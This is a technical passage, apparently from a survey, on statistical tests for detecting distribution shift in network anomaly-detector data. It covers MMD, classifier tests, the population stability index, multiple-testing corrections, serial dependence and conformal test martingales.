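The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when each bin has the same share of items in both windows, and large when the new window has many items in bins that used to be nearly empty. A rise in DNS lookups from 4% to 37% of connections gives 0.56, and a rise from 4% to 6% gives 0.0045. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the value. The population stability index is the sum of the divergences in the two directions.

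This method needs only one pass through the data and stores the reference window as a list of counts, so it suits a small device. However, a permutation test needs the number of items in each bin for both windows, not just the shares.

If a histogram bin was empty in the reference window and contains anything now, the divergence is infinite. The usual fix gives every empty bin a small artificial share, but the divergence then depends on the size of that share. For a bin that now holds 1% of the items, an artificial share of 1 in 10,000 contributes 0.046 to the divergence, and a share of 1 in a million contributes twice that. Sampling noise also inflates the divergence. With 20 bins and 200 items in each window, it averages roughly 0.1 when nothing has changed, about twenty times the value for the rise in DNS lookups from 4% to 6%. A permutation test accounts for this inflation because the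 permuted statistics are inflated too, but a fixed alarm level copied from another system does not.

Binning features together soon becomes impossible as their number grows. Ten bins for each of 14 features make 10¹⁴ combinations, nearly all of them empty. For this reason, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) omitted a partition-based test from the high-dimensional experiments in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*.

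### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton and colleagues proposed a statistic that compares whole records without bins. It starts from a kernel $k(x, y)$, a function that measures how similar two items are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x - y \rVert^2/\gamma^2)$, which equals 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. With $m$ old items $x_i$ and $n$ new items $y_j$, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

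$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

MMD² is the average similarity among old items, plus the average similarity among new items, minus twice the average similarity between an old item and a new one. If both windows come from the same distribution, an old item resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. For the eight scores, with $\gamma$ = 0.20, the average similarity is 0.824 within each window and 0.159 between them, so MMD² is about 1.33.

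The name comes from an equivalent definition. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines the quantity as the largest difference between a function's average over one window and its average over the other, for any function in a certain class of smooth functions. The function that produces the largest difference is high where old items are more common and low where new ones are, so it can show an operator which kind of traffic has changed.

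The kernel determines which kinds of shift the statistic can detect. With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With other kernels, it is also zero for some pairs of different distributions. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two can't separate distributions that have the same mean and variance but differently heavy tails.

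The bandwidth matters in practice even for a characteristic kernel. If $\gamma$ is very small, each item looks similar to almost nothing but itself, and the statistic is mostly noise. If $\gamma$ is very large, all items look alike, and the statistic detects little beyond a difference in averages. The usual choice is the median distance between items in the pooled windows, which gave the 0.20 above. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines the results from several kernels to avoid relying on one choice.

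MMD takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of items. Two windows of 1,000 have about 2 million pairs, and two windows of 10,000 have 200 million, though each permutation can reuse the same similarities. Rabanser and colleagues compared representations on up to 10,000 images but stopped their kernel tests at 1,000 because of the computation required. Gretton and colleagues also give a version whose computation grows in proportion to the number of items. It needs more data for the same power, but it can take less computation overall when data are plentiful. More recent work, such as *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025), approximates the full statistic instead.

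### Why kernel tests lose power with many features

Kernel tests had a reputation for working well in high dimensions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) traced this partly to how researchers had designed their simulations (*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*). In one common design, every feature has a normal distribution and the shift moves the average of every feature by 1. Each added feature then provides more evidence of the shift, so the power doesn't fall. Reddi and colleagues instead moved the average of only one feature by 1, which keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions constant however many features there are. The power then fell as they added features, at every bandwidth they tried.

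If there are $d$ features, each with variance 1, the squared distance between two items from the same window averages $2d$. Between an old item and a new one it averages $2d + 1$, because the shift in one feature adds only 1. Random variation in the squared distance has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$, which is about 11 for 14 features and 79 for the 784 pixels of a small image, so variation in the unchanged features makes the shift hard to detect.

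Reddi and colleagues also calculate that the true MMD² shrinks towards zero in this design as the number of features grows. For the Gaussian kernel defined above, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 2\left(1 + \frac{4}{\gamma^2}\right)^{-d/2}\left(1 - e^{-1/(\gamma^2 + 4)}\right).$$

The table compares a fixed bandwidth of 1 with one that grows with the number of features, roughly as it would under the median rule.

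| Features | MMD² with $\gamma = \sqrt{d}$ | MMD² with $\gamma = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 0.019 | 0.0000046 |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 4 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 784 | 0.00035 | 4 × 10⁻²⁷⁵ |

A small MMD² does not by itself prove that a test has low power, because the noise in the estimate can shrink too, and Reddi and colleagues say that their mathematical analysis is inconclusive on this point. Their simulations are stronger evidence. When the features were normally distributed, the median rule gave the highest power of any bandwidth they tried. It did worse when the features had Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, and the kernel had a matching form. The best bandwidths in that case were much larger, growing in proportion to $d$ or even $d^2$. The median rule is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it isn't safe to use by default.

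Which test works best depends largely on how many features a shift affects. Dimming a camera changes every pixel, and a kernel test on the raw image may detect that well. A browser update that alters one packet-size feature out of a hundred is harder to detect, and testing each feature separately or testing a reduced representation is likely to work better.

### The accuracy of a classifier

A classifier can learn which features matter. The operator labels every old item 0 and every new item 1, trains a classifier on half of the data to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the other half:

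$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{held-out items assigned to the correct window}}{\text{all held-out items}}.$$

If the windows are the same size and nothing has changed, the classifier's accuracy should be near 50%, as it would be from guessing. Rabanser and colleagues compare the accuracy with 50% using a binomial test, the same calculation used for coin tosses. At α = 5%, accuracy is significantly above 50% if it reaches 61% on 100 held-out items, or 53.2% on 1,000. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) presented classifier-based testing as a simple and little-explored alternative to the classical and kernel tests.

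The method can use any classifier, so it works on images or text as easily as on tables. The classifier also helps explain an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues rank the items by how confidently the classifier assigns them to the new window and show the top ones to the operator. The main drawback is that every comparison requires training a new model, which can take a lot of computation for a neural network.

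*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two further drawbacks. The items used for training can't be used in the test, which is a problem when windows are small, and accuracy is a coarse measure, which reduces the test's power. In the DNS example, if lookups rise from 4% to 6% of connections and nothing else changes, the best possible classifier labels lookups "new" and everything else "old", and is right only 51% of the time. An alarm requires 53.2% accuracy when each window has 1,000 connections and half of them are held out, and this classifier would reach that only about 0.1% of the time. Comparing the two shares directly on the same data would raise an alarm a little over half the time.

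Part of the loss comes from counting a barely confident guess the same as a near-certain one. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead. If $c(x)$ is the true probability that item $x$ belongs to the new window, and the windows are equally large, then

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is the basis of the most powerful test between two known distributions. A classifier with good probability estimates therefore approximates that test, though poor calibration loses some of the power.

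### Reducing each item to a one-class score

A cheaper approach trains a model on older data alone and uses it to turn each item into one number. A one-class classifier learns a boundary around most of its training data and scores new items by where they fall relative to it. The server in OCLADS tests the images it receives in this way. For each new batch, Marinova and colleagues proceed as follows:

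1. Train a one-class support vector machine, a standard classifier of this kind, on stored images from earlier batches, leaving out the most recent one.
2. Score the images in the most recent batch and in the new batch.
3. Compute the squared distance between the two cumulative distributions of scores.
4. Shuffle the images between the two batches many times and recompute the distance each time.
5. Calculate the p-value with the formula above, and send the device an updated model if it is at or below 5%.

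The first step leaves out the most recent batch because a model scores its own training data differently from new data, and that difference would make the shuffling invalid. The permutations take little compute because the server scores each image only once. Each batch contains at least 15 images, which allows at least 155 million divisions, so the number of divisions does not prevent a small p-value.

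Splitting the older data in two involves a trade-off. Huo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency*, note that more training data give a better score, while a larger comparison sample gives finer p-values. They also treat the p-value of a single item as a permutation test. If $n$ older items that the classifier did not train on have anomaly scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the p-value of a new item with score $s$ is

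$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : s_j \ge s\}}{n + 1}.$$

This is the earlier formula with a test window of one item, where the window takes each of the $n + 1$ places in turn. Statisticians call the result a conformal p-value. With 200 older items, its minimum is 1/201, about 0.005.

An operator can test for shift by combining the conformal p-values of all the items in a window. Fisher's method computes $-2\sum \ln p_i$, which gives great weight to a few very small p-values. The Sum method adds the p-values. The Storey method counts how many exceed a chosen level, and the Quantile method uses the p-value at a chosen rank.

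### How the tests compare

No statistic is best for every shift, and none can guarantee to detect every shift at a given sample size. Gretton and colleagues prove this with a construction that is easy to apply to network traffic. Suppose somebody replaces live traffic with random picks from a recording of 10,000 genuine connections. The distribution has changed, because only those 10,000 records can now occur. But a window of 100 contains no repeats about 61% of the time, and it is then exactly like a window of genuine traffic, so no test on those 100 records could tell the difference.

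Comparisons of power therefore always concern particular shifts. In *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025) compared eight tests on one-dimensional scores. Marinova and colleagues cite this work in choosing the test for OCLADS. The older sample had 200 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on the origin. The new sample had 100 points, and a varying share of them came from the same distribution recentred on (4, 4). Each point's score was its distance from the origin, and α was 5%. The eight tests were the four combinations of conformal p-values, the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and three permutation tests. The permutation tests used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the squared distance, and a statistic from a one-class support vector machine fitted to the permuted statistics, not to the data.

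Over 2,000 simulations, the two Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and the Sum method had the least power, while the other five methods performed similarly to one another. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests did poorly because the alarm level given earlier is a gap of 16.6 percentage points for samples of 200 and 100. Nearly all displaced points lie further out than nearly all ordinary ones, so the gap roughly equals the displaced share of the new sample, and the test becomes reliable only when well over a sixth of the new points have moved. A method based on the most extreme scores needs far fewer displaced points. If nothing has changed, the three highest scores out of 300 will all come from the new sample only 3.6% of the time, so three displaced points could be enough.

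The simulation represents a shift in which a few items become very unusual, and the ranking could change for a milder shift. In another of their simulations, which tested whether outliers made up more than half of the new sample, Fisher's method was fairly powerful when the displaced points were at (4, 4) but very weak when they were at (2, 2). The scores also came from a fixed formula that suits the data perfectly, whereas a trained one-class classifier would add its own errors. For an operator worried about small groups of strange connections, the results are a good reason not to rely on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance alone, but they are much weaker evidence about a slight change in all the traffic.

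## Balancing false alarms against missed shifts

For any test statistic, lowering the significance level α reduces false alarms but makes the test miss more shifts. Larger windows reduce both errors but take longer to fill.

### Window size, shift size and delay

At α = 5%, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm when the gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds 0.19 with 100 items in each window, or 0.06 with 1,000. If a shift opens a true gap of 0.10, the test will usually miss it with the smaller windows and nearly always detect it with the larger ones. Halving the gap needed to trigger an alarm, at the same α, requires four times as much data.

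The calculation is simplest for a test that looks for a rise in the average anomaly score. Suppose the shift raises the average by $\delta$ standard deviations. The number of items needed in each window is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $z_u$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $u$ (1.64 for 95%, 0.84 for 80%). For 80% power this gives:

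| α | Rise of 0.5 standard deviations | Rise of 0.2 | Rise of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50 | 310 | 1,240 |
| 1% | 80 | 500 | 2,010 |
| 0.1% | 120 | 770 | 3,090 |

Making α fifty times stricter takes only two and a half times as much data, while detecting a shift half as large takes four times as much. An operator with plenty of data can therefore use a strict α, but on a device that sends 50 items a day, the same choice could delay detection by weeks.

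To see how larger windows affect the delay, suppose 100 scores arrive each day and the reference window is so large that its own sampling error is negligible. The operator can test each day's 100 scores or wait for a week's 700. Both plans have the same 5% chance of a false alarm per week, so each daily test uses α = 0.73%. If a shift begins at the start of a week, the average time to an alarm is roughly as follows.

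| Rise in average score | Daily windows | Weekly windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 1 day | 7 days |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 13 days | 8 days |

The weekly test detects the small shift sooner but takes six days longer than necessary to detect the large one. A large shift probably does more damage per day, so weekly windows alone would be a poor choice for most detectors.

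These figures assume a simple change in the average. For other changes, the operator can estimate both error rates by simulation. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) does this by running the test 100 times with no change, then 100 times for each kind of change, such as a change in the variance of the features or in their correlations.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an operator tests 1,000 windows, of which 20 contain a real shift, with 80% power and α = 5%. The test detects 16 of the 20 shifts and raises false alarms on 49 (5%) of the other 980 windows. About three quarters of the 65 alarms are therefore false, even though the test is working as designed.

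The general formula follows from the same count. Let $\pi$ be the share of windows with a shift and $\beta$ the probability of missing one, so that the power is $1-\beta$. Out of $N$ windows, $N(1-\pi)\alpha$ give false alarms and $N\pi(1-\beta)$ give true ones, so

$$\text{false share of alarms} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\alpha}{(1-\pi)\,\alpha + \pi\,(1-\beta)}.$$

When shifts are rare, raising the test's power does little to reduce the share of alarms that are false. Even with 100% power, 71% of alarms in this example would be false. At 80% power, α would have to be below 1.6% for true alarms to outnumber false ones.

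Axelsson made the same argument about flags on individual events in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Because intrusions are rare, the false-positive rate limits how useful an intrusion detector can be, and the rate it needs may be too low to achieve. An operator who runs a shift test on top of an anomaly detector faces this problem with both the test's alarms and the detector's flags.

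### Choosing α from the costs

A false share of 75% may be acceptable if checking an alarm takes a minute and a missed shift lets attacks through for a month. Let $c_F$ be the cost of a needless update and $c_M$ the cost of a missed shift, less the cost of the update that it would have required. The expected cost per window is

$$C(\alpha) = (1-\pi)\,\alpha\,c_F + \pi\,\beta(\alpha)\,c_M.$$

The miss rate $\beta(\alpha)$ depends on α because a test with a stricter α misses more shifts. The table applies the formula to the same 1,000 windows, using the test for a rise in the average score. It assigns a loss of 1 unit to a needless update and either 10 or 100 units to a missed shift.

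| α | False alarms | Missed shifts | False share of alarms | Total cost, $c_M$ = 10 | Total cost, $c_M$ = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 196 | 1.0 | 91% | 206 | 296 |
| 10% | 98 | 2.3 | 85% | 121 | 326 |
| 5% | 49 | 4.0 | 75% | 89 | 449 |
| 1% | 10 | 8.7 | 47% | 97 | 883 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 14.5 | 15% | 146 | 1,455 |

The cost is lowest at the α where a small further increase would add as much cost in false alarms as it saves in missed shifts. For this test, that happens when the alarm level, in standard errors, is

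$$z = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,c_F}{\pi\,c_M},$$

where $d$ is the average size of the test statistic under the shift, here 2.49. The best α is about 3% if a missed shift costs 10 times as much as a needless update, 17% if it costs 100 times as much, and 0.25% if the two cost the same. The customary 5% has no special standing.

Operators rarely have a good estimate of $\pi$, and the power depends on a shift that hasn't happened yet. A later test can usually catch a missed shift, because a lasting shift will still be there in the next window. In that case, $c_M$ should cover only the harm done until the next test. Even with uncertain inputs, a rough calculation with a few plausible costs seems better than using 5% by default.

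### The population stability index

Banks often skip significance levels altogether and apply a fixed alarm level to the population stability index. With $p_i$ and $q_i$ again for the old and new shares of items in bin $i$, the index is

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that the usual rule treats a population stability index below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial change. Yurdakul (2018) objects in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use these levels without reference to either false alarms or missed shifts.

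The error rates depend heavily on the number of items. If nothing has changed and the reference shares are known exactly, $n$ times the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bins minus one. With ten bins, the alarm level that gives 5% false alarms is therefore about $16.9/n$, which is 0.34 for 50 items, 0.085 for 200 and 0.0017 for 10,000.

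Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, simulated a million datasets for each setting to find how often the index reaches 0.25, the level at which the rule may call for a new model. With ten equally common bins, they found:

| Items in the test window | No change | Shift with a true index of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
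| 200 | under 0.01% | 4.3% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 0.03% |

The first column of results shows a clear fault in the rule. The second is less clearly a fault, because with more data the index settles near its true value of 0.1, below the 0.25 threshold at which the rule calls for a new model. The decision to update should depend on whether a shift of that size harms the model, which the index does not measure.

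For an anomaly detector, the usual levels can be far too lax. In the earlier example, false positives triple from 1% to 3% of normal items. An index with one bin on each side of the threshold is then only 0.02, which is no substantial change under the rule. Ten equally filled bins would dilute the change further.

Significance tests have the opposite fault when samples are large. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers goes from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, though few bankers would care about the change. (The calculation treats the old 50% as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both samples would give about 2.5%, which is still below 5%.)

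Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerance $\delta$, instead of whether anything has changed. Their statistic is $\sum_i (q_i-p_i)^2/p_i$, and they derive its alarm levels from the worst case the tolerance allows. A larger tolerance, $M\delta$, separates shifts that call for closer monitoring from those that call for a new model.

Allowing a tolerance $\delta$ suits anomaly detectors well, but the recommended setting partly defeats its purpose. Potgieter and colleagues tie $\delta$ to the standard error of a bin's share, so the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal bins, the threshold for the most serious category is a shift equivalent to about 31 borrowers in each bin of 500, or 0.3 percentage points per bin. An operator would do better to base the tolerance on consequences, such as how large a rise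 in false positives analysts could handle.

### Many days and many features

If the distribution hasn't shifted, a test at α = 5% has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$, and the expected number is 1.5. Testing 14 independent features separately gives a 51% chance of at least one false alarm each day, and about 21 false alarms from the 420 tests over 30 days.

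The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, $m$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false alarm is at most $m \times \alpha/m = \alpha$. This holds even if the tests are correlated, as long as each p-value is valid. With α = 0.05 and one test for each of 14 features, the threshold for each test is 0.05/14, or about 0.36%.

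The correction lowers the power. A test for a rise that has 80% power at α = 5% has about 42% at 0.36%, and needs twice as much data to get back to 80%. Correcting for all 420 tests in the month reduces its power to about 12%. When features are correlated, the correction loses more power than necessary, because tests on 14 features that move together behave more like a few independent tests.

False discovery rate control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false detections among all detections, counting that share as zero when there are none. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works as follows:

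1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le k\alpha/m$.
3. Report a shift in the $k$ features with the smallest p-values.

Suppose four of the 14 features have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.013, and the rest are above 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits for the first four are 0.0036, 0.0071, 0.0107 and 0.0143, so the procedure reports all four. Bonferroni reports only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg's standard guarantee on the false discovery rate requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence.

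This procedure is useful for finding which features have changed, but it doesn't reduce the chance of an alarm on a day without changes any further than Bonferroni does. When no feature has changed, every detection is false, so limiting the false share to 5% means limiting the chance of any detection to 5%. Either method, applied separately each day, still gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm over 30 independent days.

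### An experiment with 30 days of monitoring

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* measured such false alarms on Adult Income, a census dataset with 14 features and about 30,000 usable rows. Each simulated day drew a random batch of 50 to 500 rows and compared it with a fixed reference. The experiment ran for 30 days with five random seeds and tested five methods:

- the population stability index, with ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2
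- the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at α = 5%
- maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) at α = 5%, with 100 permutations
- least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the squared difference between two densities, with the same settings
- a logistic regression trained to tell the batch from the reference, with an alarm at a ROC-AUC of 0.6

With no shift, the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30, was:

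| Method | 50 rows | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The stability index and the classifier improve with batch size because their alarm thresholds stay fixed while the noise shrinks. The chi-square approximation predicts this pattern, but at 100 rows it gives about 7 alarm days instead of the 29 observed, even if an alarm on any of 14 features counts. Rare categories that leave bins nearly empty may explain the difference. The study's advice to use the index only above about 200 rows therefore shouldn't be applied to other data or numbers of bins.

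The study then gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years over ten days and recorded the share of those days that had an alarm. Judging by the false-alarm counts reported with these results, the batches seem to have had 200 rows each.

| Method | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability index | 40% | 66% | 74% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 30% | 68% | 86% | 90% |
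| LSDD | 8% | 48% | 64% | 74% |
| Classifier | 0% | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| MMD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test took an average of 7.4 days to detect the 5-year shift and 2.0 days to detect the 20-year shift. MMD's failure fits the known weakness of kernel tests when only one feature changes. Scaling may also have contributed, because the dataset includes a census weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands and the study lists no rescaling step, so that column could have dominated the distances.

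The study's account of the Bonferroni correction is inconsistent. According to the text, the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the tables show identical counts with and without it for all three tests and all ten batch sizes. The study also gives the corrected level for 14 features as 0.007, which would be right for seven features, when 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The table of detection rates covers only the uncorrected tests, so the study gives no figures to support the loss of sensitivity it describes.

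The uncorrected counts are also suspiciously low. A single daily test at α = 0.05 should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 separate tests should give an alarm on about half the days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged 0.22 false alarms in 30 days across the ten batch sizes. One test a day at α = 0.007 would give 0.21, so the "uncorrected" runs may have used the corrected level by mistake. If so, the detection rates for the three significance tests are also too low, and the ranking of the five methods is unreliable. The results for the stability index don't depend on α and are the most useful part of the study.

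### When successive items are related

That experiment drew its rows at random, so they were independent, as permutation tests require. Network connections are not independent, and shuffling them destroys their bursts and slow swings. The permuted windows then differ less from each other than two real windows would, so the alarm threshold is set too low.

Suppose the correlation between successive anomaly scores is 0.5 and halves with each further step. The variance of a window's average is then three times what it would be for independent scores, and a two-sided test at α = 5% that assumes independence gives false alarms 26% of the time. If the correlation is instead 0.8 and is multiplied by 0.8 with each further step, the variance is nine times as large and the false alarm rate is 51%. Larger windows don't lower these rates, because the variance stays three or nine times too large. *Least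 Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) similarly reports that dependence can severely inflate the error rate of regression tests, even with unlimited data.

*A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) measured how dependence between data points affects the false alarm rate of MMD tests, using pairs of 500-point samples from the same distribution. When all the points were independent, a permutation test at α = 5% gave false alarms 4% of the time. When both samples came from a Gibbs sampler, which generates each point from the previous one, the rate was 68%. On synthetic sounds whose waveform changed slowly, it was at least 96.5%.

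Their remedy, the wild bootstrap, leaves the items in order. It multiplies the terms of the statistic by a random series that changes slowly, so that neighbouring items get similar multipliers, and repeats this many times to find the alarm level. The best version brought the false-alarm rate for the Gibbs samples down to 6%. For the sounds, the rate remained higher, falling from 15% to 11% as the samples grew, while the power rose from 60% to 99.5%. The user must set how long the dependence lasts, and the method's guarantee holds only if the dependence fades with time. *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* (2025) develops a related bootstrap for comparing averages, which also preserves the correlation between successive errors.

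When a model keeps updating itself, its past scores affect how it produces later ones. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) concludes that p-values computed from such scores are invalid unless a remedy restores exchangeability (the property that all orderings are equally likely) or the test allows for dependence. Before relying on any method, an operator can run it on pairs of past windows from a period without known changes, keeping the items in their original order, and count how often it raises an alarm.

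Dependence between tests has a different effect from dependence between items, and can make the first false alarm come later on average. If the test window slides forward one item at a time, successive tests use almost the same data. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on such windows, using independent data and α = 0.1%. Independent tests would give the first false alarm after 1,000 steps on average. With a reference set of 3,000 items, the actual average was 11 times as long for windows of 100 items and 72 times as long for windows of 500. When windows overlap, false alarms tend to come in runs separated by long quiet periods.

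Cobb and Van Looveren point out that when a test's first false alarm comes later than intended, the test has less power than it could have had at the intended rate. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn of the opposite error, in which a 5% level at each step allows a much higher chance of a false alarm over a whole run. They simulate complete runs without a change and set their threshold so that only 5% of the runs contain any alarm.

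## Testing a stream continuously

The tests so far compare windows whose sizes the operator fixes in advance. On a live stream, an operator may prefer to test after every new item and raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance level doesn't account for this repeated testing. Suppose a test compares the average of all scores so far with a known normal average, at α = 5%, and stops at the first significant result. If nothing has changed, 10 equally spaced tests give a false alarm 19% of the time, and 100 tests 37% of the time. If the stream never ends, a false alarm is certain. A Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests to be set in advance, which isn't possible for a stream with no fixed end.

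### Limiting how often, or whether, false alarms occur

The average run length is the expected time until a continuously running test raises an alarm when nothing has changed. It is written $\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]$, where $\tau$ is the item at which the alarm comes and ∞ means that no shift happens. Independent tests at level α have an average run length of 1/α, so one test a day at 5% gives a false alarm every 20 days on average.

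Detection delay is the time from the start of a shift to the alarm. If the shift begins just after item $\nu$, the expected delay is $\mathbb{E}_\nu[\tau - \nu \mid \tau > \nu]$, which leaves out runs with a false alarm before the shift. The delay can depend on when the shift comes, so Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, judge a test by its worst expected delay over all values of $\nu$.

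An operator can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, instead of limiting how often false alarms occur. As Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, no test can have both a limit below 100% on that probability and a finite average run length. For example, a test with a 99% chance of never raising a false alarm has an infinite average run length.

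A test with a long average run length can still often raise a false alarm early. For example, a test that raises an alarm on the first item half the time, and otherwise after 2,000 items, has an average run length of about 1,000. Some of the methods below rule this out by guaranteeing that if the average run length is at least $A$, the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ items is at most $m/A$.

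In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) point out that when the normal distribution is unknown, a test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm must have some chance of never detecting a real shift. A stream that shifts early looks almost the same as one that had the new distribution from the start, and the test must stay silent on nearly all streams of the latter kind. Because the detection delay is sometimes infinite, its average is infinite too. If the operator can retrain the detector overnight, occasional false alarms are probably better than the risk of never detecting a shift. The stricter limit suits an alarm that takes a sensor out of service.

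### Betting against an unchanged stream

A conformal test martingale tracks the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the stream has changed. The bets are fair if nothing has changed, so a large capital is evidence of a shift. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) builds such a martingale in four steps.

1. Give the new item a score $a_n$. For an anomaly detector, this can be the anomaly score.
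2. Turn the score into a p-value from its rank among all the scores so far:

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : a_i < a_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i \le n : a_i = a_n\}}{n}.$$

3. Bet on the p-value with a function whose average between 0 and 1 is 1, such as $f(p) = 1 + \varepsilon(p - 0.5)$.
4. Multiply the capital by $f(p_n)$.

The random number $\theta_n$ between 0 and 1 breaks ties, including the item's tie with itself. Unlike the earlier conformal p-value, this one is high when the score is high. If the items are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely and the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so no bet can make money on average. Setting ε = 1 bets on high p-values, ε = −1 bets on low ones, and ε = 0 makes no bet.

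The table uses the eight scores from the permutation example, with the four old ones in mixed order. Every bet is on high p-values, so the multiplier is always $p + 0.5$. For simplicity, every $\theta_n$ is 0.5.

| Item | Score | Earlier scores below it | p-value | Multiplier | Capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
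| 3 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 (new) | 0.40 | 4 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.23 |
| 6 (new) | 0.45 | 5 | 0.92 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| 7 (new) | 0.50 | 6 | 0.93 | 1.43 | 2.48 |
| 8 (new) | 0.55 | 7 | 0.94 | 1.44 | 3.56 |

If every later score also set a new record, the capital would pass 100 at item 17. In practice, the scores would settle at their new level. With only four old scores for comparison, that level would soon look normal and the capital would stop growing. Vovk and colleagues saw this "decay" in some of their experiments. A longer record of normal data postpones it.

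How much capital justifies an alarm? Ville's inequality gives the answer. For capital $S_n$ that starts at 1 and can't go below zero,

$$P(S_n \ge c \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

if nothing changes. Suppose more than 1% of gamblers could reach 100. They could all stop there, and the average fortune would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. An operator who raises an alarm at a capital of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long the stream runs and however often the operator checks.

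The operator doesn't know whether a shift will raise or lower the scores. Vovk and colleagues use a strategy called the Simple Jumper, which starts by splitting the capital equally among three accounts, with ε = −1, 0 and 1. Before each bet, it takes 1% of the capital in each account and shares the total equally among the three.

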